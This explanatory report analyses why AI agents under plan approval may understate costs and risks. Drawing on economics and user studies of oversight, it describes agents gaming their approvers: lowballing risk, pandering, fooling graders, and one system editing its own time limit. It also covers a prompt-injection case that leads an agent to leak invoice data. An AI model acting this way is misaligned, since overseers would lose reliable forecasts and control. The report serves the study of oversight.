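# Plan approval for AI agents and the incentive to understate costs and risks

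## How plan approval works and whose forecasts it relies on

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language and pursues it by running commands, editing files or calling other services. Because these actions can do damage, many agents work under plan approval, which means they describe what they intend to do and may act only after a person or another system agrees. The *proposer* submits the plan. In this report the proposer is usually the agent, but a contractor bidding for a job or a ministry asking parliament to approve a railway is also a proposer. The *approver* decides whether the plan goes ahead, and may be a user, an official, a parliament or an automated reviewer.

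The approver bases the decision largely on a *forecast*, which is the proposer's stated expectation of the plan's cost, duration, chance of success, risks and side effects. A *side effect* is a consequence of carrying out the plan that is not part of its goal, such as deleted data or polluted water. The weakness of this arrangement is that the party asking for approval also supplies most of the evidence for granting it.

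### From request to action

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes how an AI agent handles a request. A user states a goal, and the language model interprets it and breaks it into steps. Software around the model then carries out those steps, with access to files, accounts and outside services, and returns an output. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*.

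An agent may misread the goal when it writes a plan, or it may write a sound plan but improvise badly when it meets an obstacle. When the company Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. An approver can compare a plan with the goal, but has only a forecast of how the agent will carry it out.

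In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues describe a plan mode they built for Excel at Microsoft. While planning, the agent can read the workbook but has no tool for editing it. It asks questions where the request is ambiguous, then presents a plan of at most seven steps, one sentence each. The user can rewrite, reorder or delete steps, or ask for changes in the chat. Nothing in the workbook changes until the user presses a button, and the user can choose to run only the first few steps. Some agents can also return to planning after they start work. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) can draft a revised plan when a failed test or a conflict between software packages shows that the old one no longer fits.

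A seven-sentence plan has little room for costs and risks, and in practice the forecast is often only implied. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files in open-source software projects, which most often contained implementation steps, the files involved, and how to test the result. If a plan doesn't mention outages, an approver will probably assume that the agent expects none worth mentioning.

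Other systems show the approver at least one number. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. Its approval card lists the sample wells the agent may touch, the objective, the method, and the maximum number of injections into the instrument.

### A database migration

Suppose an agent proposes to move a company's records to a new database. The migration is worth 10,000 dollars to the company. It truly costs 6,000 dollars, and it carries a 10 percent chance of an outage that would cost a further 50,000. The expected net value, meaning the average result over many such migrations, is the benefit minus the cost minus the probability of the outage times its cost:

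10,000 − 6,000 − (0.10 × 50,000) = −1,000 dollars

If the company goes ahead, it gains 4,000 dollars nine times out of ten and loses 46,000 dollars the tenth time, an average loss of 1,000 dollars.

The approver relies on the agent's forecasts and accepts any plan whose forecast net value is zero or more. With the true figures, it would reject the migration. If the agent puts the chance of an outage at 8 percent instead of the true 10 percent, the forecast net value is exactly zero and the plan passes. The plan also passes if the agent gives the correct risk but puts the cost at 5,000 dollars.

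One of the two errors is easier to discover afterwards. An *overrun* is the amount by which actual cost or time exceeds the forecast behind the approval. If the approver accepted a forecast cost of 5,000 dollars and the bill comes to 6,000, the company can see as soon as the bill arrives that it has an overrun of 1,000 dollars, or 20 percent.

A wrong probability leaves no such trace. Checking it requires knowing the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10 percent probability happen. A single migration is almost no evidence of calibration, because it will most likely go well whether the true risk of an outage is 8 percent or 10. Even 100 independent migrations with a 10 percent risk produce ten outages on average, with a standard deviation of three, so a forecaster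 who always put the risk at 8 percent would seem accurate. The gap between 8 and 10 percent reaches two standard deviations only after about 900 migrations.

### Who knows which number

Economists study this kind of problem in principal-agent theory, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) counts among the foundations of AI oversight. The theory deals with delegation under information asymmetry, where the party doing the work knows things that the party who ordered it does not.

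In the migration, the company and the agent each know some things better than the other. The company probably has a better idea of what the new database is worth and what an outage would cost the business. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system where user and agent draft the plan together, cites the user's prior knowledge as one reason for planning jointly. But the agent has just read the code, the configuration and the logs. The 6,000 dollar and 10 percent figures depend on these, and the approver gets both figures from the agent.

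An approver could learn what the agent knows by reading everything it read, but few do, because this would take up most of the time that delegating was supposed to save. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, several said that they do not always read an agent's displayed reasoning closely, because it takes too long or there is too much of it. How closely they watched depended on the task's risk and complexity, their trust in the agent and time pressure. Passi and Singh add that users hand over discretion as well as labour. The agent chooses the procedure, so the approver may never learn of a safer one that the agent passed over.

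An agent can know more than the approver and still get its forecast wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists honest mistakes among the reasons an agent may do something dangerous. For instance, an agent may mistake a shared resource for a test copy and misjudge how far a command's damage would spread. That agent would understate the risk even if it reported its forecast honestly. The same post mentions an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, the live one that a business depends on, though Anthropic attributes that case to overeagerness.

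### Approving a plan and permitting a command

Plan approval is different from a permission prompt, where the user decides whether the agent may run one particular command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network in manual mode. Plan mode is for exploring the code before changing anything. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Recent versions start terminal sessions in auto mode by default.

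How much an approved plan permits depends on the product. In the laboratory system, one sign-off covers the whole campaign, and the software then checks each submission against the approved terms without requesting another sign-off. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), approving a plan in Claude Code also switches the permission mode, so the option the user chooses when approving determines whether they review later edits one by one.

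Approval prompts for single commands can miss risks that a plan would show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Misled by instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would disclose the raw data the user wanted withheld. The outage risk in the migration likewise depends on the sequence of steps and the state of the database, so no single command shows it. An approver would need to weigh that risk when reviewing the plan.

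People treat plans and permission prompts differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users may reject a plan because it leaves something out or takes an approach they dislike, and the post does not break rejections down by reason, so the 39 percent figure does not show that users catch bad forecasts. It is decent evidence that they read plans, which is consistent with *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study in which developers put most of their supervisory effort into the planning stage in order to have less to supervise later.

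Anthropic's post also reports an experiment on how well people review single commands. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, however long the session had run. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed. The remaining 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

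This evidence has several limits. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, since the post announces that the classifier will replace manual prompts as the default. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so they may have clicked through prompts more freely than a developer working on a live system would. The fall from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but if people who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, part of the fall reflects differences between testers. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. The experiment shows how little protection human approval gives once clicking has become routine, but it bears only indirectly on plan approval because it tested single commands, with no plans or forecasts.

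The information shown to approvers strongly affects how many unsafe actions they approve. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on actions proposed by an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. Participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, and 43 percent when they saw the exact details of the command. With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, they still approved 32.5 percent, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 39. Organizing the same facts around the combined consequence of the steps lowered the share to 24 percent, but the study was too small to rule out chance for that last improvement.

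### User studies of plan approval

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on plans. In the study, 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. About half could edit the agent's plan, and the rest had to accept it unchanged. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

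Among the participants who could not edit, between 79 and 97 percent trusted the flawed plans, depending on the task and the group. More than 80 percent trusted the plan for a task to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. That plan put both trades into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so one of the trades never took place. The plan looks complete to anyone who does not know about this limit.

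Letting people edit the plans did not help them tell good ones from bad. Editing slightly raised the average quality of the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale. On the three tasks where the plan was already correct, it lowered the average from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For one of these tasks, setting an alarm, the agent then carried out the task correctly less often.

He et al. used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when their study appeared. Agents now write much better plans, so approvers see fewer bad ones. But people may not have become any better at spotting the bad plans that remain. Passi and Singh suspect they have become worse, because an agent that is nearly always right makes its users complacent.

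Kumar and colleagues ran their Excel study in February 2026 with a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 24 spreadsheet users. Only ten participants made any change to the agent's first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to. They were much more willing to answer questions, and replied to 88 of the agent's 99. Of participants' new requirements in plan mode, 37 percent came in reply to a question and 7 percent after reading the plan. The finished workbooks were about the same with or without planning. Planning seems to have worked well for finding out what users wanted, but much less well as a check on what the agent proposed. However, the tasks, such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film, gave participants little reason to look for danger.

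Neither study showed its participants a cost estimate or a probability of failure. The closest evidence on how approvers would treat one comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent on a statistical study and then recommended a policy. At each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

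Both options were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake, whereas accepting an 8 percent outage risk in place of 10 percent would be. But these specialists could have settled each question on their own, while the person approving the migration usually cannot work out the 10 percent figure independently.

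## Why approved forecasts come out too optimistic

Forecasts behind approved plans tend to be too favourable for two separate reasons. First, a proposer that gains from approval has an incentive to *lowball*, which means to state a cost or risk below what it expects, or would expect if it checked. Second, approvers pick plans whose forecasts look good, and some look good only because of errors in the plan's favour. Because of this *selection effect*, chosen plans turn out worse than forecast on average even if every proposer is honest. Proposers may also have *optimism bias*, an unintended tendency to forecast better results than occur, but neither reason depends on it.

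Luck and lowballing also require different remedies. An approver can correct for luck with a formula, because the correction doesn't change how much luck affects the forecasts. But a proposer that learns of the correction can offset it by lowballing more.

### What a low forecast earns

With its true cost of 6,000 dollars and its 10 percent risk of an outage, the database migration loses the company 1,000 dollars on average. If the agent reports a cost of 5,000 dollars and a risk of 5 percent, the forecast net value becomes:

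10,000 − 5,000 − (0.05 × 50,000) = +2,500 dollars

The migration now passes easily.

Suppose approval is worth B to the proposer and rejection is worth nothing. If someone later finds the forecast to be false, which happens with probability d, the proposer loses L. With an honest forecast, the proposer gets nothing, because the approver rejects the migration. With an understated one, the proposer gets B − dL on average, and so does better by understating whenever B is larger than dL. If L is five times B, this holds as long as the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

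An understated cost is much more likely to be discovered than an understated risk, because only the cost appears on a bill. A calculating proposer would therefore report the true cost and understate only the risk, putting it at 8 percent, which is just low enough to be approved.

A software agent has no salary or order book, so B has to come from training. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers must design training tasks carefully because models otherwise converge on unintended solutions that score well. Understating costs and risks is one such solution if accepted plans earn reward and nobody checks the forecasts, and an agent can learn it without intending to deceive.

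In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) work out how large the exaggeration becomes. In their model, an agent states its confidence that an action will succeed and receives a score for accuracy, plus a reward if the approver lets it act. The accuracy score is the Brier score, which deducts the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the honest forecast has the highest expected score. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a reward for approval removes this property.

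In the migration, the true chance of avoiding an outage is 90 percent, but the approver requires a forecast of 92 percent. Forecasting 92 percent worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004, on a scale where complete confidence in a wrong answer receives a penalty of 1. If accuracy and approval carry equal weight, any approval reward above 0.0004 makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

The approver might instead use a softer rule, under which the chance of approval rises in step with the stated confidence. The agent's best exaggeration is then the weight on approval divided by twice the weight on accuracy. If approval weighs a tenth as much as accuracy and successful approval earns a reward of 1, the agent overstates its confidence by 5 percentage points and reports a 10 percent outage risk as 5 percent. Detecting an exaggeration half as large takes four times as many outcomes, because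 the number needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration's size.

Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with language models in 540 configurations, choosing the best of several outputs each time. The results confirmed all five hypotheses, and they replicated the experiment on two more model families. Because they set the reward themselves, the experiment supports the theory but does not show how much weight approval carries in training commercial agents.

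### What happens when approvers discount every forecast

An approver who expects proposers to understate costs and risks will discount their forecasts. Suppose half of all proposers are honest and the other half overstate the net value of their plans by 3,500 dollars, as in the migration example. The approver cannot tell them apart, so it subtracts the average exaggeration, 1,750 dollars, from every forecast. It then rejects an honest plan worth 1,500 dollars, because the adjusted value is −250 dollars, but still approves the migration, whose adjusted value is +750 dollars.

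The honest proposer has just had a good plan rejected because of a discount meant for proposers who exaggerate. It can avoid this next time by adding 250 dollars to its forecast. As more proposers do the same, the average exaggeration rises and the approver has to raise the discount, which pushes the remaining honest proposers to exaggerate too.

If everyone exaggerated by the same known amount, the approver could subtract it and recover the true values, though a newcomer who reported honestly would do badly. Such uniform exaggeration is perhaps more realistic for AI agents than for contractors, because thousands of users deal with the same model and its habits may be fairly regular. But as long as exaggeration carries no penalty, the proposer of a bad plan can always add a little more. In the extreme case, all proposers submit whatever forecast will get their plan approved, and the approver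 learns nothing from it.

### Pandering: choosing the plan that looks better

Incentives can also distort which plan the agent proposes, even if every number in it is accurate. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who knows the value of each project but cannot prove it. The adviser and the decision-maker agree on which project is better and disagree only about the option of doing neither, from which the adviser gains nothing.

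Their main example can be recast as a choice about databases. The agent can propose either replacing the old database or tuning it. The replacement is equally likely to be worth 1,000 or 7,000 dollars, and the tune-up is equally likely to be worth 4,000 or 6,000. Only the agent knows the actual values. The approver can reject the proposal and spend the money on something else that is certain to be worth 5,200 dollars.

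Suppose the agent always recommended the better project. If it recommended replacing the database, the approver would know that the replacement is worth 7,000 dollars, because a replacement worth 1,000 would lose to any tune-up. If it recommended a tune-up, the approver would learn only that the replacement is worth 1,000. The tune-up could still be worth 4,000 or 6,000, an average of 5,000, which is less than the approver could get by spending the money elsewhere. The approver would therefore accept every replacement and reject every tune-up, even though the tune-up is worth more on average, at 5,000 dollars against 4,000.

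An agent that foresees this is tempted to recommend the replacement when it is a dud. Che and colleagues show where the game settles:

- If the replacement is worth 1,000 dollars and the tune-up 4,000, the agent recommends the replacement anyway one time in three. In every other case it recommends the better project.
- Fewer of the weak tune-ups now reach the approver, so a recommended tune-up is worth 5,200 dollars on average, exactly as much as the alternative.
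- The approver accepts every replacement and one in four tune-ups. At that rate, an agent with two weak projects is indifferent between a certain 1,000 dollars and a one-in-four chance of 4,000.

The approver gets 5,750 dollars on average, but would have gotten 6,000 by letting the agent choose freely. A more attractive alternative makes this worse, because the agent then has to pander more often to keep its tune-ups credible. Once the alternative is worth more than 5,500 dollars, the agent can no longer persuade the approver, who rejects everything, including replacements worth 7,000.

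The approver could also commit in advance to accepting every replacement and a quarter of the tune-ups. The agent would then have no need to pander, and the approver would average about 6,075 dollars. But the approver would sometimes have to approve a plan it expects to lose money on, and few approvers would keep doing that. In the general version of the model, even the best commitment only reduces pandering.

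The case for letting the agent choose depends on its ranking the projects as the approver does. An agent that cared only about approval would have no reason to prefer the better project, so delegating to it would be a mistake. But the pandering itself seems quite likely in AI agents. An agent that learns from users' decisions may propose a tool or method they recognise when an unfamiliar one would suit the job better. Comparing its forecasts with outcomes would not expose this, because the familiar plan may perform exactly as forecast.

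### When high forecasts pay

Some arrangements reward *padding*, which means forecasting a higher cost than the proposer expects. Suppose the migration actually costs 3,000 dollars, which leaves the company a net gain of 2,000 dollars after allowing for the outage risk. A contractor who keeps any unspent budget can gain 2,000 dollars by forecasting a cost of 5,000, the highest at which the plan still passes.

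Proposers of good plans raise their cost forecasts toward the threshold, while proposers of bad plans lower theirs toward it. An approver who sees many forecasts just above the threshold has reason to be suspicious, but can't tell from a forecast alone whether it was raised or lowered. A stated cost of $5,000 may come from a proposer who expects to spend $3,000 or from one who expects to spend $6,000.

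Padding a forecast also benefits a proposer whose performance review depends on staying within budget. If the cost follows a bell curve with an average of 6,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 1,000, it will exceed a forecast of 6,000 half the time and a forecast of 7,000 about one time in six. An AI agent has the same incentive if it loses reward for exceeding a declared limit on time, computing power or experiments. Under such a rule, the laboratory agent mentioned earlier, whose approval card states a maximum number of injections, would benefit from requesting more than it needs, and the approver would then have permitted the extra injections.

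A proposer can overstate one number and understate another. Suppose the agent forecasts a cost of 6,500 dollars for the original migration and an outage risk of 7 percent. The net value comes to zero and the plan passes. The migration then costs 6,000 dollars, less than forecast, and the company concludes that its agent is careful with estimates. But because the agent understated the outage risk, the company still loses 1,000 dollars on average. A proposer's good record on costs is therefore weak evidence that its risk forecasts are accurate.

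### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the plan with the best forecast tends to produce optimistic forecasts even without any of these incentives. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be an overestimate.

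Suppose an honest agent drafts ten migration plans, each truly worth −1,000 dollars. Its forecasts of net value have independent, bell-shaped errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 3,080 dollars, so the best forecast averages −1,000 + 3,080 = +2,080 dollars. The more plans the agent drafts, the better the best one appears:

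| Plans drafted, each worth −1,000 dollars | Average of the best forecast | Chance that at least one plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,000 | 31% |
| 3 | +690 | 67% |
| 10 | +2,080 | 97.5% |
| 30 | +3,090 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | +4,020 | over 99.9% |

The effect grows slowly after the first few plans. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) studies software agents that improve by keeping the best of several candidates. It gives an upper limit on the average disappointment, equal to the standard deviation of the error times √(2 ln K), where K is the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises that limit by only 41 percent. Halving the standard deviation cuts the limit in half, so making forecasts more accurate helps more than reducing the number of candidates.

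The curse also weakens when some plans are clearly better than others, because the best plan is then usually chosen for its true value rather than for an error in its forecast. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated the size of this effect for three options in a correction to their original paper. When the true values are equal, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper had understated the 0.54 figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

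An approval gate, where the approver accepts or rejects a plan, can make approved forecasts too optimistic even when there is only one plan. Here the approver accepts a plan if its forecast is at least zero. A plan worth −1,000 dollars therefore passes when its forecast is at least 1,000 dollars too high, which happens 31 percent of the time. The forecasts that pass are about 2,280 dollars too high on average, although the average error over all forecasts is zero. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) makes the same point about changes that an AI system proposes to itself.

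Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse does not mean the optimizer is choosing badly. If the company has to carry out one of the ten plans, and all the forecasts are equally reliable, the plan with the highest forecast is still the best bet. In plan approval, however, the approver can also reject all ten. The approver therefore compares the highest forecast with zero, and if that forecast is 3,080 dollars too high, the approver may accept a plan that should have been rejected.

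### Shrinking the winning forecast

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with what the approver knew beforehand. Call the plan's true value V and its forecast F, where F is V plus an error. Before seeing the forecast, the approver believes that migrations like this one are worth m on average, with a standard deviation of s. The error averages zero, has a standard deviation of e and is unrelated to V. Forecasts then vary from plan to plan with a variance of s² + e², and only the s² part reflects real differences between plans. If everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of the true value is:

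m + w(F − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

For the migration, let m be −1,000 dollars, s 1,000 and e 2,000. The weight w is 1,000,000 / 5,000,000, or 0.2. Only a fifth of any forecast's distance from the average is likely to be real, so a forecast of +2,080 dollars becomes:

−1,000 + 0.2 × (2,080 + 1,000) ≈ −380 dollars

The approver should reject the plan. To reach zero after this correction, a forecast would have to be at least +4,000 dollars.

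Unlike a flat discount, this correction lowers unreliable forecasts more than reliable ones. Suppose another plan has a forecast of only +1,000 dollars, but the standard deviation of its forecast error is 500 dollars. Its weight is 0.8 and its corrected value is +600 dollars, so it passes even though the plan with the higher forecast fails.

It is hard to know what to assume about plans in general. Readers raised this objection to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), which explains Smith and Winkler's method to a general audience. One reader suspected that the correction only replaces one set of fallible estimates with another. The objection is partly right, because the assumptions can change the verdict. If the true values of migrations have a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars instead of 1,000, the weight rises to 0.5, and the same forecast of +2,080 becomes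 +540. The verdict changes at a standard deviation of about 1,400. An approver with records of similar migrations could estimate the standard deviation, but one facing a new kind of task would be guessing.

The formula also assumes honest errors. A proposer that knows the approver will shrink its forecast by this rule needs only to report +4,000 dollars. Overruns among approved plans do not show which problem the approver has, because lowballing and selection both produce them. Forecasts for the rejected plans could show which, since they would be too pessimistic on average if selection were the only cause and could be too optimistic if proposers were lowballing. But those forecasts can't be checked, because nobody carries out the rejected plans. This is one reason researchers still dispute whether megaproject overruns come from deception or selection.

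### Agents that draft many plans

An AI agent can write ten plans in the time a contractor needs for one, and may show the user only the plan with the highest forecast. The user can still benefit from this. If the plans' true values vary with the standard deviation of 1,000 dollars assumed above, the chosen plan is worth about 690 dollars more than a typical one. But its forecast is about 3,440 dollars higher than a typical forecast, so most of the apparent improvement is chance error in the forecast.

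If the assumptions about m, s and e are right, the corrected value of each plan depends only on its own forecast, so the approver does not need to know how many other plans the agent discarded. The approver does need to know if the agent made ten independent forecasts of *one* plan and reported the best. The best of ten exceeds the plan's true value by 3,080 dollars on average, so +2,080 is the forecast to expect from a plan worth −1,000. The same problem arises when an agent resubmits a rejected plan with revised numbers. If each revision has a new, independent error, the losing migration passes after about three attempts on average.

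Forecasts from the same model often share errors. If the agent has misread a configuration file, all ten of its forecasts may be wrong in the same way. Suppose the errors consist of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1,600 dollars and a separate part for each plan with a standard deviation of 1,200. The total standard deviation is still 2,000 dollars, but only the separate part affects which plan looks best, so the error in the best of ten forecasts averages about +850 dollars instead of +2,080. The shared part is harder to notice, however, because it shifts all ten forecasts together and so doesn't show up when the plans are compared.

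Hu and Tang measured the curse in AI systems that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 questions not used for selection. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. In a preregistered experiment, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the selection questions than on unused ones when there were 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256.

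In runs where the researchers could check every candidate, and the choice rested on 16 questions, shrinkage brought the winners' average measured advantage to within 0.6 points of the true figure, compared with 5 points without it. However, over whole runs, acceptance rules based on the same idea did not produce better instructions than keeping whatever scored best. These were test scores rather than forecasts of cost and risk, but choosing among noisy estimates works the same way for both.

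These calculations also make the approver's position look somewhat better than it is, because they assume bell-shaped errors that are equally large for every plan. Real forecasters make larger errors in unfamiliar situations. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, yet the whole benefit it predicts for the best option is illusory. The search for the best option leads to situations where the model had little data and makes large mistakes. An agent with a good record on ordinary migrations could make the same mistake when it finds an unusual plan that appears far better than the rest.

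Searching through more plans can make the chosen plan worse, as well as making it fall further short of its forecast. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small mathematical model that selects whichever of n outputs has the highest score on a flawed measure. As n grows, the true value of the selected output rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls toward 0.10 as the selection settles on a poor output that the measure overrates.

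### Turner's argument against aligning agents to evaluations

In that model the search finds the overrated output by chance. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) considers an agent that looks for such outputs on purpose. He describes a design with an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which evaluates them. If the developers get the actor to care about high grades, it will search for any plan that earns one, including plans that do so by fooling the grader.

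Turner illustrates the point with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A boy who cares about her judgement gains from deceiving her, and the cleverer he is, the better he will be at it. Turner argues that replacing the mother with a smarter judge does not solve this. He was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent confident if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He calls any scheme that requires people to evaluate every plan an AI might devise an "optimizer's curse-maximizing design pattern".

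He allows for some exceptions. A grader that accepts only a short list of known plans gives the actor nothing to exploit, and a very small set of possible actions should cause little trouble. But he thinks a three-paragraph description in plain English gives a smart agent enough room to find seriously misleading proposals. Many plans that agents now submit for approval are at least that long.

In the comments on the post, the researcher Rohin Shah accepted that agents might trick their evaluators but asked what the alternative was. He pointed out that someone still has to instil the right values in the boy who cares about hard work, and that this can fail too. The boy might come to value difficulty for its own sake, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse grades. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining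 errors. He thought that considering two or three plans instead of thousands gives no protection either, unless one knows how the agent arrived at those few.

Turner replied that slightly wrong values are less dangerous than a slightly wrong grader. People with imperfect values generally manage to pursue what they care about, whereas an actor seeking high grades will exploit the grader's worst mistake. Shah was unconvinced, arguing that a developer who rewards an agent for making diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and the agent would then pursue pictures just as hard.

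Shah seems right that instilling values does not avoid the problem of mistaken targets, though neither Shah nor Turner showed which approach fails less often in practice. Turner's argument is stronger against approval as an agent's goal than against approval as a check on its plans. If an agent is trying to migrate a database, a company can require it to get approval without making it care about the approver's opinion. The danger comes from training the agent on approvals. Turner cautions that rewarding an agent for something does not necessarily make it pursue the reward, but the agent may still pick up a habit of understating costs and risks, because training can favour low forecasts whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

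Turner also concedes that the boy who values hard work can overrate a bad plan by accident, though not by searching for one. Such an agent would still be subject to the ordinary optimizer's curse, and an approver could shrink its forecasts using the formula above. The formula fails for an agent that seeks out the approver's mistakes, because the errors then favour the agent instead of averaging zero, and they probably grow as the agent becomes more capable.

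## Evidence from megaprojects and environmental approvals

Governments have long approved projects based on the proposer's forecasts. For many completed projects, such as railways, researchers can compare the cost forecast at approval with the final cost. Most comparisons find overruns, often large ones, but researchers still disagree about how much of the error is deliberate. Far fewer people have checked proposers' predictions about side effects such as pollution.

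### Overruns in 258 transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) is the best-known comparison. It uses data, collected over four years, on 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The projects opened between 1927 and 1998 and cost about 90 billion US dollars in total at 1995 prices. Individual projects cost between 1.5 million and 8.5 billion.

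For each project, they compared the construction budget at the time of the decision to build with the actual construction cost, adjusted for inflation. If they could not find an estimate from that time, they used the closest one available. It was usually a later estimate, which probably makes the overrun look smaller than it was.

Costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Projects in sample |
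|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 167 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 33 |
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 58 |
| All | 27.6% | 38.7 | 258 |

Rail projects overran by 34 percent on average in Europe, 41 percent in North America and 65 percent in a group of ten developing countries plus Japan.

The researchers also checked whether estimates had improved over time. Among the 111 projects whose decision year they knew, they found no significant relation between that year and the size of the overrun, and they concluded that estimates had not improved in 70 years. That conclusion is a little too strong. The overruns varied so widely that a modest improvement could easily go unnoticed in 111 projects, though a dramatic one would probably have shown up.

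The sample was not random. The researchers found cost data on 343 projects and dropped 85 because the data were unreliable or incomplete. They think the true overruns are larger than the sample shows, since managers of badly run projects have reason to withhold their figures. But some of the data came from audits and earlier studies of overruns, which may have concentrated on troubled projects, so the sample could also overstate overruns.

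*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the original results held up when the sample grew to 806 projects and then to 2,062. Other researchers' averages vary widely. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites studies that found an average overrun of 8 percent for Norwegian roads and 135 percent for roads funded by US development aid.

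Forecasts of a railway's benefits have been even further off. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reports that 25 rail projects carried 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast on average. For twelve urban rail projects he had figures on both sides, with costs 40.3 percent above forecast and traffic 47.8 percent below. Suppose a city approves a line because its forecast benefits are 1.5 times its cost. If benefits are proportional to traffic and the line does as well as the average of those twelve, the true ratio is:

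1.5 × 0.522 / 1.403 ≈ 0.56

The city would get back a little over half of what it spent.

### The argument that planners lie

Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded in 2002 that the best explanation was *strategic misrepresentation*, which means deliberately distorting a forecast to get a plan approved. They called this lying, in the ordinary sense of making a statement intended to deceive. They reached this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives:

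- If honest mistakes and poor methods were to blame, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve as methods improve. Neither was true.
- Optimism bias would explain why estimates are too low. But an entire profession would have to stay optimistic for 70 years without learning from its results, which they found hard to believe.
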